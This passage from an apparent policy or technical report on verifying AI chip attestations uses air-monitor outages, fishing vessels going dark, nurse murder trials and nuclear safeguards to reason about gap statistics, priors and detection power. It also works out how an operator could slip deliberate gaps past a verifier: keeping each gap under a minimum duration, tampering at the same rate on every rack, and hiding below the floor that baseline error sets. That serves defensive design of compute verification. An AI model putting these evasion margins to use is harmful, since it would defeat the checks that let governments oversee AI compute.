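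A second source of data can show what a monitor missed when it wasn't recording. Mu and colleagues estimated missing fine-particle readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving closer ones more weight. On days when the monitor had been working, these estimates explained 81% of the variation in its readings. The estimates suggest that the suspicious monitors' missing days included more very dirty days than their recorded days did. Monitors that weren't suspicious showed no such difference. But the method could fill in only 39% of the missing values, because many monitors had no other working monitor close enough.

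Satellites can measure pollution without relying on neighbouring monitors. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used them to study monitors that run every sixth day on a schedule the EPA published in advance. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off, and more than 7% higher in counties close to violating the standard. When an agency permanently closed a monitor, the six-day pattern disappeared. This is strong evidence that the schedule caused the pattern, since weather and traffic would not have changed when the monitor closed. In this case, polluters were adjusting their behaviour to a fixed monitoring schedule.

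The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared estimated particle levels at 1,187 sites on days when their monitors were on with days when they were off, between 2014 and 2020. Estimated levels were about 4% higher on off days at sites meant to run daily, and about 9% higher at sites meant to run every third day. The result for sites meant to run every sixth day was inconclusive.

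The inspector general then tested 877 sites individually. Some sites had changed schedule, so there were 1,032 tests, and the analysts divided the usual 5% significance threshold by that number. The table shows how many sites still had a significant difference.

| Planned schedule | Sites tested | Dirtier air when off | Dirtier air when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 609 | 22 | 24 |
| Every 3rd, 6th or 12th day | 423 | 151 | 17 |

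Only the daily sites resemble a chip that is supposed to report all the time, and their results are almost perfectly balanced. At the ordinary 5% threshold, 71 daily sites had dirtier air when off and 43 when on, which points towards concealment, but not strongly. The imbalance is much greater at the other sites, but their monitors were off on a schedule. It illustrates the risk of predictable checks, which Shavit's random snapshots are meant to avoid.

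The evidence for the 4% and 9% figures is also weak. The regressions did not control for season, location or wildfires, and whether a monitor was on explained at most about 0.5% of the variation in pollution. The estimated pollution levels came from a model that combined satellite images and weather with readings from ground monitors, so they were not fully independent of the monitors being tested. The results also fit poorly with Zou's, which showed a clear effect at sites that run every sixth day but no general effect at sites that run every third day.

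The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the inspector general. An earlier EPA screen had found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors were missing more data on highly polluted days than on other days. If the EPA used the usual 5% threshold, chance could explain most of those 79. The inspector general stressed that its results did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. Even so, the EPA stopped publishing the schedule and agreed to build a screening tool by January 2026.

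The same investigation shows that a stated cause is weak evidence unless someone checks it. Agencies explain missing readings by choosing from 143 codes, and the EPA lets them decide how to interpret the codes. The inspector general estimated that the San Francisco Bay Area's agency would enter about 3,000 codes for missing particle readings in three years. In a 2024 audit of that agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points in detail.

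### Fishing vessels that stop broadcasting

Many ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up these signals but miss many of them. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) used more than 28 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019 to try to separate gaps caused by poor reception from those caused by crews switching the transponder off.

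They began by mapping reception. For each square of ocean, one degree on a side, they calculated how many messages a day satellites received from the average vessel, then interpolated to a finer grid. They made separate maps for the two classes of transponder. A gap counted as deliberate only if it met all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Innocent explanation it guards against |
|---|---|
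| It lasted at least 12 hours | The number of satellites overhead changes greatly from hour to hour |
| It began more than 50 nautical miles from shore | Signals interfere in crowded coastal waters, and vessels move out of range of receivers on land |
| It began where satellites normally receive more than 10 positions a day | Reception is poor in some parts of the ocean |
| Satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the previous 12 hours | The vessel's own signal was already weak or intermittent |

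The researchers chose the last threshold by testing many versions of the rules against gaps that another satellite company, exactEarth, had labelled as deliberate or not. Of the gaps the final rules flagged, 86% were labelled deliberate, and the rules flagged 3.7% of those labelled not deliberate. The paper's combined accuracy score, which gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching every case, implies that the rules caught only about half of the deliberate gaps.

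That 86% also depends on how common deliberate gaps are. The published figures imply that about a third of the gaps in the test were deliberate. If 5% of a chip fleet's gaps were deliberate, only about 40% of the gaps flagged by rules with the same error rates would be deliberate.

The rules flagged 55,368 gaps by 5,269 vessels across the whole record. These gaps hid 4.9 million hours of activity, up to 6% of the total for fishing vessels with transponders in the waters studied. More than 40% of the hidden hours were in four areas. Three of these were already known for illegal fishing, namely the northwest Pacific, the waters next to Argentina's, and the waters next to those of West African countries.

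A deliberate gap is often legal. Most fishing vessels don't have to carry AIS, and crews can generally switch it off without penalty, according to *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, published by Global Fishing Watch, a vessel-tracking organization that helped conduct the study. Some crews switch it off to hide from pirates, and others to hide a good fishing ground from competitors. In one hotspot, off Alaska, American trawlers were probably hiding from each other, but the US government could still see them through a separate tracking system that they may not legally disable.

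To look for motives, Welch and colleagues compared places where vessels went silent with places where they fished and kept broadcasting. Gaps were more common near the borders of foreign or disputed waters, and where refrigerated cargo ships waited to collect catches. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally. Another vessel turned off its main transponder but left one running on its fishing gear. The second signal showed that it met a cargo ship, but both vessels had permission to transfer fish in that region.

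Later work suggests that most silence has technical causes. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) attributed only 11–16% of the fishing activity hidden by gaps in that region to deliberate switching off. The researchers also compared deliberate gaps with reported shark catches and found seven areas where vessels were often silent in shark habitat but crews reported few sharks. They estimated that these crews may have caught 30,000 to 48,000 more sharks than they reported, but consider this probably too high because a silent vessel may be travelling instead of fishing.

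The reception maps need updating too. Global Fishing Watch's *Data Caveats* says that its current list of suspected gaps still relies on reception data from 2017 to 2019. If reception has since worsened somewhere, the rules could misclassify new technical gaps as deliberate.

Rules that look for gaps in a vessel's signals cannot find a vessel that never broadcasts. Researchers compared AIS signals with satellite radar, which detects ships whether or not they carry a transponder. According to ESA's *Map reveals untracked fishing vessels around Sicily and Tunisia* (2024), about 75% of industrial fishing vessels had not appeared in public tracking systems, though not all of them were required to broadcast. A verifier would face the same problem with undeclared chips.

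### What a chip verifier could use instead

All these studies used evidence beyond the gaps themselves. The alerts recorded when an agency had a motive. Neighbouring monitors, satellites, radar and the transponder on the fishing gear recorded what happened while the main monitor was not reporting. A chip verifier would need both kinds of record, and the table lists some possible sources.

| Evidence in the other fields | Possible equivalent for chips | Main weakness |
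|---|---|---|
| Pollution alerts | Dates when the verifier gives notice of an inspection | An honest operator may also do maintenance before a visit |
| Neighbouring monitors and satellites | Electricity meters on each rack | A meter can't show whether the work was permitted |
| Transponder on the fishing gear | Network taps outside the chips | They miss work that stays inside one server |
| Maps of satellite reception | The verifier's own record of network faults | It goes out of date when the network changes |

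Inspection notices are a good substitute for alerts because the verifier can choose their dates at random, as it can with challenges to chips. A calendar of large training runs is a worse substitute because a heavy workload can break a chip, while dirty air doesn't break an air monitor.

Electricity meters would be most useful for checking specific excuses. Suppose a rack has ten nodes that each draw about 10 kilowatts when busy. All ten stop attesting for six hours, and the operator blames a failed power feed. If the verifier's meter shows the rack drawing 100 kilowatts throughout, that explanation is false. If the operator blames the network instead, the readings can't disprove it, because chips can keep working when their link to the verifier fails. A meter is also unlikely to distinguish an ordinary reboot from one that loads unapproved firmware.

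The verifier would also need to trust whoever runs the outside equipment. China's central government transferred control of air monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms it selected. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to monitor them. An operator might similarly win over a contractor that maintains the verifier's meters.

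Welch's rules would be harder to transfer. They raise few false alarms partly because they ignore every gap shorter than 12 hours, which makes sense for fishing trips. If a verifier set a minimum duration, the operator could keep its deliberate gaps shorter than that, since a reboot takes only minutes.

The air and fishing studies also examined behaviour from before their tests existed, so agencies and crews had no reason to disguise their gaps from those tests. An operator that has signed an agreement will probably know the tests in advance. Mu and colleagues could also compare hundreds of monitors in cities with different incentives, while one company or government may control every rack in a fleet. If it tampers everywhere at the same rate, no rack will stand out.

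## What criminal trials show about reading clusters as intent

Investigators can use a list of suspicious air monitors to decide where to look, but a criminal court has to reach a verdict about one person. Trials of nurses whose patients died or collapsed unusually often are the closest parallel to a dispute over missing attestations, because nobody knew at the start whether anyone had acted deliberately. In the best-documented case, a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment in 2003, and another court acquitted her in 2010.

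### Where "1 in 342 million" came from

De Berk came under suspicion in 2001, after a patient died suddenly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Staff there listed "incidents", meaning emergencies in which a patient needed resuscitation. Investigators added incidents from two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where De Berk had worked some years earlier. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, acted as the court's statistician. The table shows the data he used in 2002, as reported in *Elementary Statistics on Trial* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010). The last column gives the result of applying his method to each ward.

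| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents on her shifts | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift on a ward was equally likely to have an incident, whoever was on duty, and that incidents were independent. If a nurse works S of N shifts and the ward has I incidents, the chance that exactly L of them fall on her shifts is then hypergeometric:

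P(L) = C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L)/C(N, I)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Elffers multiplied the Juliana result by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, because the incidents there had drawn attention to de Berk. That gave about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three wards' probabilities together to get about 1 in 342 million (335,000 × 73 × 14).

Elffers told the court that this didn't prove murder. According to *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2022), he suggested that de Berk might be a bad nurse, have had harder shifts, or be the victim of a set-up. The judges rejected the first two explanations and ignored the third.

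In 2004, an appeal court convicted the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders, and said that statistical calculation had played no part in its decision. But it required convincing proof of only one or two murders and inferred the others largely from the improbability of her being present at so many incidents. The toxicological evidence for the key death was later discredited. At the retrial, the judges praised the nurses' efforts to save the patients and blamed medical errors for shortening their lives.

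### Nurses who differ for innocent reasons

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong pooled the three wards, which gave de Berk 14 of 27 incidents on 201 of 1,734 shifts. Under Elffers's assumptions, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 3.8 million. They then let nurses have different incident rates, drawn from an exponential distribution (the gamma mixture with k = 1). If a nurse expects m incidents on average, the chance of n or more becomes

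[m/(1 + m)]ⁿ

With m = 201 × 27/1,734 = 3.13 and n = 14, this is about 1 in 49.

There are plausible reasons for nurses to differ. The nurse decides when to call a doctor, so a cautious nurse may record more incidents. Nursing staff also told the researchers that dying patients tend to die in the company of nurses they feel comfortable with, though the researchers knew of no statistical study of this.

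The 1 in 49 probability depends heavily on how much rates vary between nurses. Under the exponential distribution, two randomly chosen nurses have a two-thirds chance of differing in rate by at least a factor of two. That variation seems rather large, though Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong call it modest. If the standard deviation of the rates were half the mean instead of equal to it, the probability would be about 1 in 720.

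The expected number, 3.13, also comes from a rate that includes de Berk's own incidents. The other nurses had 13 incidents in 1,533 shifts. Using their rate would lower the expected number to 1.70 and the probability to about 1 in 640. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) points out that nobody had the other nurses' individual records, so there was no way to measure how much those nurses differed from one another.

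Meester, Collins and colleagues (2006) argue in *On the (ab)use of statistics* that no best number exists, because each analysis answers a slightly different question and requires subjective choices. Two of them were expert witnesses for the defence, and the judges kept asking them for better numbers than Elffers's. The table compares results from some of the analyses.

| Data and assumptions | Probability of a result at least this extreme |
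|---|---|
| Elffers: three wards' probabilities multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| All wards pooled, equal rates | 1 in 3.8 million |
| All wards pooled, rates vary with half the exponential's standard deviation | 1 in 720 |
| All wards pooled, rates vary exponentially | 1 in 49 |
| Red Cross wards only, equal rates within each ward | 1 in 45 |

A verifier would be in a better position than the court because it could measure how much racks differ in fleets it trusts. It should also choose its statistical model before making an accusation, and publish the results under reasonable alternative models so that both sides can see whether the answer varies widely, for example from 1 in 49 to 1 in 720.

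### Labels chosen after suspicion arose

The shift data were unreliable before anyone analysed them. The hospital had no formal definition of an incident, and staff relied partly on memory, already knowing whom the investigators suspected. Investigators discarded some incidents outside de Berk's shifts. In several cases, medical experts said an incident was suspicious because she had been present. After finding that one incident attributed to her had happened during her holiday, they reclassified it as a non-incident.

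Small corrections to the data can change these probabilities greatly. De Berk had worked three shifts on ward 41, not one, which raises that ward's probability from 1 in 73 to about 1 in 25. For the Juliana ward, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculated that one forgotten incident outside her shifts would raise the probability from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million. Eight such incidents, in 887 shifts, would raise it to about 1 in 1,900.

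The case of Ben Geen, an English nurse, raises a similar question about labels. In 2006, a jury convicted him of two murders and of seriously harming 15 other patients at a small hospital in Banbury between December 2003 and February 2004. The hospital's investigators had picked out 18 patients over one weekend. According to the preprint of *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021), the team had access to 4,000 patient records but examined only those from Geen's shifts.

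The prosecution said patients had stopped breathing unusually often. A chart shown to its medical experts listed seven admissions to critical care with a relevant diagnosis in December 2003, compared with five a year earlier. The hospital's archived records, which the defence obtained much later, listed four for each month. Normally, about five times as many patients had both heart and breathing failure as had breathing failure alone. The Justice Gap's *Ben Geen* reports that this pattern reversed during the three months in question.

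Gill, who worked for Geen's defence, believes that staff relabelled ordinary emergencies once they suspected Geen. The prosecution's account, in which Geen caused extra cases of breathing failure, doesn't easily explain why the other category shrank. But the case against him also included a syringe containing a muscle relaxant, which he had in his pocket when police met him at the hospital. Efforts to reopen the case had not succeeded by 2022. The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust the chart, but it can't establish whether Geen harmed anyone.

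A verifier could make the same mistake when deciding which gaps are "unexplained". Suppose 20% of gaps normally lack a convincing explanation, about the same share as in Lablup's cluster, and a suspect rack has six gaps. An analyst who knows the rack is under suspicion might reject the operator's explanation for four of them. The chance of four or more is 1.7%. If an analyst without that knowledge would have rejected only two, the relevant chance would be that of two or more, which is 34%, and the apparent evidence of tampering would come from two doubtful judgements.

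The verifier can also check for relabelling, as Gill, Fenton and Lagnado did. If unexplained gaps rise by 20 while memory faults fall by 20, somebody may be labelling the same kind of failure differently. Deliberate gaps would add to the normal ones, so the total should rise.

After these cases, the Royal Statistical Society commissioned guidance on investigating medical staff. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), Green, Gill and colleagues recommend an investigating panel independent of both the suspect and the hospital. They also recommend "blinding" experts, which means withholding facts that they don't need and that could bias them. For example, a toxicologist can test a sample without knowing whether the suspect had access to the patient.

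In their invented example, a nurse works mainly in the morning, when more patients die. The p-value for the link between the nurse and suspicious deaths is 0.017 before adjusting for the time of day and 0.378 after. If biased investigators count two more deaths as suspicious when the nurse is on duty and two fewer when the nurse is off duty, the adjusted p-value falls to 0.031.

Green and colleagues wrote their guidance for medical cases and left others to decide whether it applies elsewhere. Blinding would be easy to apply to attestation gaps. One team could deal with the operator while another classified each gap without seeing the rack number or what the node had been running. Inspectors could examine a mix of boards from silent and ordinary nodes.

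They should also look for innocent differences in how gaps are recorded. A conscientious nurse who checks patients often will find more emergencies. Similarly, an eight-minute reboot will nearly always show up as a gap if the rack reports every minute, but usually won't if it reports hourly.

### Testing a suspect on the data that raised the suspicion

The incidents at the Juliana hospital first made de Berk a suspect and then supplied most of the statistical evidence against her. Elffers tried to correct for this by multiplying the probability by 27. Meester and colleagues object that this number was arbitrary, because Elffers considered only the nurses on one ward, while a striking cluster anywhere in the hospital or the country could have started an investigation. They compare his approach to calculating the chance that a lottery winner would come from a particular street after learning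 where the winner lives.

They dealt with this by leaving out the Juliana data and testing only the Red Cross wards. That gave the p-value of 0.022, or 1 in 45, which they considered weak evidence of a link but still uncomfortable. Even this test used data that investigators had collected after they began to suspect her.

A verifier can usually do better by waiting for new data. If a rack in the example fleet attracts attention because it had seven gaps in March, the verifier should test its April record. The rack should average 1.5 gaps, and the chance of five or more is 1.9%. A high count in April would make it much less likely that March was a coincidence, but it wouldn't rule out a bad node, which would fail in both months. Waiting also gives the operator a chance to stop tampering.

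A verifier that checks every rack has to correct for the number of tests it runs. If it monitors 20 fleets like the example fleet and checks each rack monthly, it runs 24,000 tests a year. If five gaps in a month triggered an alarm, independent failures alone would cause about 450 alarms a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, the verifier would flag a rack only if its p-value was about 2 in a million or less, which would take at least 11 gaps in a month. A verifier that only wants a list of racks to visit could use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With either method, the verifier has to count every test it ran, including those that found nothing.

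### Combining several gap tests

Multiplying p-values makes almost any record look suspicious if there are enough tests. Ten tests that each give a p-value of 0.5 show no sign of tampering, but multiplying those p-values gives about 1 in 1,000.

Fisher's method for combining independent tests corrects for this. It asks how often the product would be that small by chance. For three p-values with product P, the combined p-value is

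P × [1 − ln P + (ln P)²/2]

Fisher's method combines Elffers's three probabilities into about 1 in 1.6 million, instead of the 1 in 342 million that comes from multiplying them. (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado report 1 in 1,000 for Fisher's method, which doesn't match those three values.) Correcting the multiplication would therefore not have been enough to clear de Berk. The more serious problems were the data, the choice of suspect and the assumption that all nurses had the same rate.

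Fisher's method also requires independent tests, and tests on one gap record usually aren't independent. A power cut that stops ten nodes raises the monthly total, the index of dispersion and the score of the affected rack. Suppose the tests of these three measures each give a p-value of 0.04. Multiplying the p-values gives 1 in 16,000, and Fisher's method gives 0.4%. But if all three results come from the same power cut, the verifier has seen only one surprising event, and the correct combined p-value may be close to 4%.

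The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which here gives 12%. It is valid however the tests are related, but it can lose statistical power. A better approach is to simulate thousands of records from the full natural-failure model, including shared outages and repeat failures, and run all three tests on each. The combined p-value is the proportion of simulated records whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the real record's. This accounts for the overlap between the tests because each simulated power cut affects all three.

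The verifier should write down the tests, the periods they cover, the rule for merging gaps and the method of combining results before it sees the record. Otherwise, it could try several versions of the analysis and report the most alarming result. It can explore the data afterwards, but it should treat anything it finds as a hypothesis to test on the next month's record.

### Setting the evidence against a prior

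The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking a p-value for the probability that nobody is guilty. Meester and colleagues find it unclear whether the Dutch court committed it in its 2003 judgment, but say the appeal court did so while questioning two of them.

The court was more careful at the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse. An epidemiologist put the probability that so many cardiac arrests had happened by chance at about 1 in 100 trillion, but the judge acquitted her because the evidence showed at most that she had been present.

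To get from the data to a probability of guilt, one also needs a prior, which is the probability of guilt before considering those data. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any one member of medical staff is a serial killer on the order of one in millions. Even if a cluster is a million times as probable under murder as under chance, it might therefore be more likely to be a coincidence than the result of murder.

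If the example fleet has 190 gaps in a month when 150 are expected, the p-value is about 0.0009. If tampering would raise the expected total to 180, the likelihood ratio is about 104 in favour of tampering, which is strong evidence. But if the verifier thought before seeing the count that there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering that month, the probability of tampering after seeing it would be only about 9%.

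Even 9% is too high if something innocent could have caused the same rise. Suppose a driver bug or another innocent fault also raises the expected total to 180 in 5% of months.

| Explanation | Probability before the count | Relative likelihood of 190 gaps | Probability after the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 94.9% | 1 | 15% |
| Honest problem | 5% | 104 | 83% |
| Tampering | 0.1% | 104 | 1.7% |

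The count almost certainly means that something has changed, but tampering remains unlikely. A higher count could rule out the normal failure rate as an explanation, but it would barely raise the probability of tampering. An innocent problem would still be 50 times as likely as tampering, so that probability could never exceed 2%.

A different kind of evidence could change the conclusion. If inspectors found unapproved firmware, and that finding was 1,000 times as likely under tampering as under either of the other explanations, the probability of tampering would rise to about 94%. Similarly, altered wills and medical records were important evidence against Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients.

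Green and colleagues argue that innocence becomes more likely if a careful investigation finds no evidence of misconduct where one would expect some. This argument is weaker for chips, because an operator may need only a short reboot that leaves little for an inspector to find.

The main difficulty with Bayes' rule is choosing the numbers. The econometrician Aart de Vos applied it to de Berk's case, starting from a prior of 1 in 100,000. He assigned likelihood ratios of 7,000 to her 14 incidents, 50 to the toxicology, 5 to a diary entry about a "compulsion" and ½ to her refusal to confess. Multiplying the prior by these ratios gives odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90% probability of guilt. De Vos thought this too low to convict her. Meester and colleagues considered his numbers almost impossible to justify. De Vos had also assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent.

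Gill, Fenton and Lagnado give an example in which a cluster of deaths and apparently hard evidence of one murder leave only a 9% probability that a nurse is a serial killer. That figure depends on the strange assumption that a killer would produce a noticeable cluster only one time in 1,000 unless something else on the ward had also changed. If a killer almost always produced one, the same calculation would give about 90%.

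A verifier has even less basis for choosing a prior. Known killers are rare among millions of medical staff, but no comparable record exists of governments or companies tampering with chip attestations, and some may have strong motives to do so. The verifier could therefore publish the likelihood ratios and show how the conclusion changes with the prior. In the example, if an honest problem were impossible, anyone whose prior for tampering was above about 1 in 105 would conclude that tampering was more likely than not. Governments could then openly debate whether their suspicion of the operator was that high before the gaps appeared.

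## How many deliberate gaps the tests would miss

A month without an alarm is reassuring only if tampering would probably have caused one. The chance of an alarm depends on how many gaps the operator adds, how long the verifier watches, and how well the verifier knows the rate of gaps caused by random hardware failure.

### When the verifier knows the natural rate

Particle physicists face a similar problem when they look for a few extra events among many ordinary ones. *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty* (Canonero and Cowan, 2026) gives the usual planning formula. If an experiment expects b ordinary events and a new process adds s more, the excess will typically be s/√b standard deviations.

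The example fleet averages 150 natural gaps a month, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the operator adds 12 deliberate gaps a month, the excess after one month is one standard deviation. Over a year, the expected number of natural gaps is 1,800, with a standard deviation of 42, so the 144 deliberate gaps are an excess of 3.4 standard deviations.

A 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the expected count. The power is then approximately

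Φ(s/σ − 1.645)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural count and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives a power of 25% after one month and 96% after a year. By Bayes' rule, one quiet month reduces the odds of this kind of tampering by only about a fifth, while a quiet year divides them by about 24.

For a power of 95%, s must be twice 1.645, or 3.29, standard deviations. That is 40 deliberate gaps in a month or 140 in a year. The number that can escape detection grows with the square root of the expected count, so only about three times as many could go undetected in a fleet ten times as large. The verifier can detect lower rates by collecting data for longer, but would need about two months to detect 30 deliberate gaps a month this reliably, 11 months for 12 a month, and almost four years for six.

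With a stricter threshold, a test misses more deliberate gaps. Physicists often require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery, which allows a false alarm about once in 3.5 million tests. Vianello (2017), in *Significance of an excess in a counting experiment*, used simulations to find how large a signal must be to pass that threshold. By those results, 66 deliberate gaps in a month in the example fleet would have a 50% chance of being detected, 85 would have a 90% chance and 102 a 99% chance. Vianello notes that no real experiment can do better than this, because the calculation assumes a perfectly known background.

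In *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes*, Fromont, Grela and Le Guével (2021) proved a lower bound on how large a change in a Poisson process must be for any test to detect it reliably. They also found tests that match this bound up to a constant factor.

A single deliberate gap is far below any of these limits. It would raise the chance of an alarm that month from 5% to about 6%. If one gap is enough to compromise a chip, a count test offers almost no protection, and the verifier has to rely on other evidence, such as physical inspection.

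### When the baseline is uncertain

If the expected count has its own standard error, σ_b, the typical excess becomes

s/√(b + σ_b²)

Suppose the example fleet's natural rate varies independently by 20% from month to month. That adds a standard deviation of 30 gaps to each month's count and 104 to the year's. Combining the yearly figure with the Poisson standard deviation of 42 gives a total of 112. The same 144 deliberate gaps are now 1.3 standard deviations, and the test's power falls from 96% to 36%. Both formulas are approximations for small signals, and the second also assumes a small baseline error. Canonero and Cowan's fuller versions give similar results of 3.35 and 1.25 standard deviations.

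An error in the baseline doesn't average out over time the way independent monthly variation does. Suppose the verifier expects 150 gaps a month but an honest operator's true average is 165. The unexplained excess will be about 15 gaps after a month, 180 after a year and 1,800 after ten years, or 1.2, 4.2 and 13.4 Poisson standard deviations. A longer record therefore makes the false accusation look stronger, and a yearly test that ignored the error would raise an alarm in about 99% of years. If the true average is 135 instead, an operator could add 144 deliberate gaps over a year and the total would still be about 1,764, below the 1,800 that the verifier expects.

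To keep false alarms at 5%, the verifier has to account for the possible error in σ. The table shows how many deliberate gaps a month it could then detect with 95% power.

| Length of record | Known rate | Rate varies independently by 20% each month | Constant baseline error of about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 107 | 64 |
| 1 year | 12 | 31 | 51 |
| 10 years | 3.7 | 9.7 | 49 |

If the baseline error stays at 10%, the number of deliberate gaps the tests would miss each month hardly falls after the first year. It can never fall below 3.29 × 10% × 150, or about 49 gaps a month. This floor is proportional to the expected count, so a fleet ten times as large with the same percentage error would have a floor of about 490. The baseline error exceeds Poisson variation once the verifier expects more than 100 gaps, which takes 20 days for the example fleet.

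A short baseline period can cause this problem even if the natural rate never changes. If the verifier estimates the rate from one trusted month with 150 gaps, the estimate has a standard error of about 8%. Every later comparison uses the same estimate, so the verifier could never reliably detect fewer than about 40 deliberate gaps a month. A trusted year would lower that minimum to about 12. If the natural rate drifted after the trusted period, the minimum would rise again, and more baseline data from the same period wouldn't help.

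In Vianello's simulated astronomical image, a small circle contained 296 photons where the surrounding area suggested about 196, an excess of 6.6 standard deviations. Vianello then supposed that a background estimate used ten times as many photons but had a 15% error from changes over time. The excess dropped to three standard deviations. Raising it above five would require reducing that error to 6%, however many photons the estimate used.

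Nuclear inspectors faced the proportional limit at full-scale plants. They once judged plants by the smallest loss that material accounting could be expected to detect. This was 3.29 times the measurement error times the amount processed. For Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, a 1% error gave 246 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. That is more than 30 times the inspectors' 8-kilogram goal. They later dropped this relaxed standard, but doing so did not reduce the measurement error.

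Power meters on AI chips have a similar limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that even if a verifier reruns the declared work on its own chips to measure its energy use, some error remains because the operator's hardware is slightly different.

A poor baseline also makes extremely small p-values untrustworthy. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, warn against assuming that the baseline error is normally distributed when the claimed number of standard deviations times that error exceeds the baseline. With a 20% error, this happens above five standard deviations. That far out, the lower end of the assumed distribution includes negative failure rates, so there is little reason to trust the upper end either.

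### What each test can detect

Suppose tampering adds ten gaps in a month, and the natural gaps are Poisson. A test of the fleet's total with a threshold of 171 has a power of only about 20%, wherever the ten gaps occur. Testing each of the 100 racks separately, with a Bonferroni correction, raises an alarm if any rack has at least eight gaps. This test is certain to detect the tampering if all ten deliberate gaps are in the same rack, but if they are scattered across the fleet, its power is about 3%, hardly more than its false-alarm rate.

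Nuclear accounting has the same trade-off, since a single yearly balance is better than monthly ones at catching a slow loss. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) explain that this is because testing the overall total gives the highest "guaranteed" detection probability, which is the chance of detecting a given loss when it is divided over time in the way that is hardest for the test to catch. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the overall total is also best when a slow loss is spread over several areas of a plant, though testing smaller areas helps inspectors find where material disappeared.

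The table compares the main tests of attestation gaps.

| Test | Tampering it has most power against | Natural events that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | A large number of extra gaps, in any pattern | A driver bug, new hardware or a baseline set too low |
| Variation in counts | Extra gaps concentrated on a few days or nodes | Power cuts, failed repairs and bad nodes |
| Location | Extra gaps concentrated in one rack or one job | A failed switch, local overheating or rack-by-rack maintenance |
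| Timing | Extra gaps during a known workload phase or just after random challenges | Heavy load, or a challenge that crashes the chip |
| Change in rate | A lasting rise that begins after an honest period | A software update, a new kind of work or a change in repair policy |

Most of the natural events in the last column are common, and several can trigger more than one test, so agreement between tests is weaker evidence of tampering than it may seem.

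Running every test also either raises the overall false-alarm rate or lowers each test's power. Avenhaus and colleagues compared several procedures on a model plant processing 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and found that none was best in all circumstances. They advised against using them all together because the false-alarm rate would get out of control. Five independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would give an honest operator a 23% chance of at least one alarm. A Bonferroni correction would lower each test's false-alarm rate to 1%, but the total-count test's power to detect 30 extra gaps in a month would fall from 76% to about 50%.

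### Measuring power in trials

The calculations above depend on their assumptions about natural failures, so a verifier should also measure the test's power directly, most easily by simulation. The verifier generates thousands of records without tampering from its natural-failure model and sets the threshold that gives the false-alarm rate it wants. It then adds a known number of deliberate gaps to new simulated records and counts how often the test raises an alarm.

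Nuclear researchers already use simulation this way, because a plant produces only one real sequence of measurements. *Nuclear Reactor Safeguarding with Neutrino Detection for MOX Loading Verification* (2023) used 10,000 simulated trials to find the smallest departure from a reactor's declared plutonium fuel that a detector would notice 90% of the time. An estimated power of 90% then has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, but that doesn't include any error from differences between the model and a real fleet. A simulator such as AIReSim could supply the basic failures and repairs, but Pattabiraman and colleagues hold the failure rates constant, so the verifier would need to add drift in those rates.

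Replaying real logs avoids some of these assumptions. The verifier takes records from clusters it trusts, inserts artificial gaps and runs the tests. The records keep their real power cuts, repeat failures and drift. The main difficulty is that few such records exist. If a test raised no false alarms in 11 independent months of honest data, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24% a month (the upper 95% confidence limit). Cutting the same months into many overlapping records would produce more trials but little new information. The verifier would also need logs of actual attestation gaps, not just of failed jobs and chip errors.

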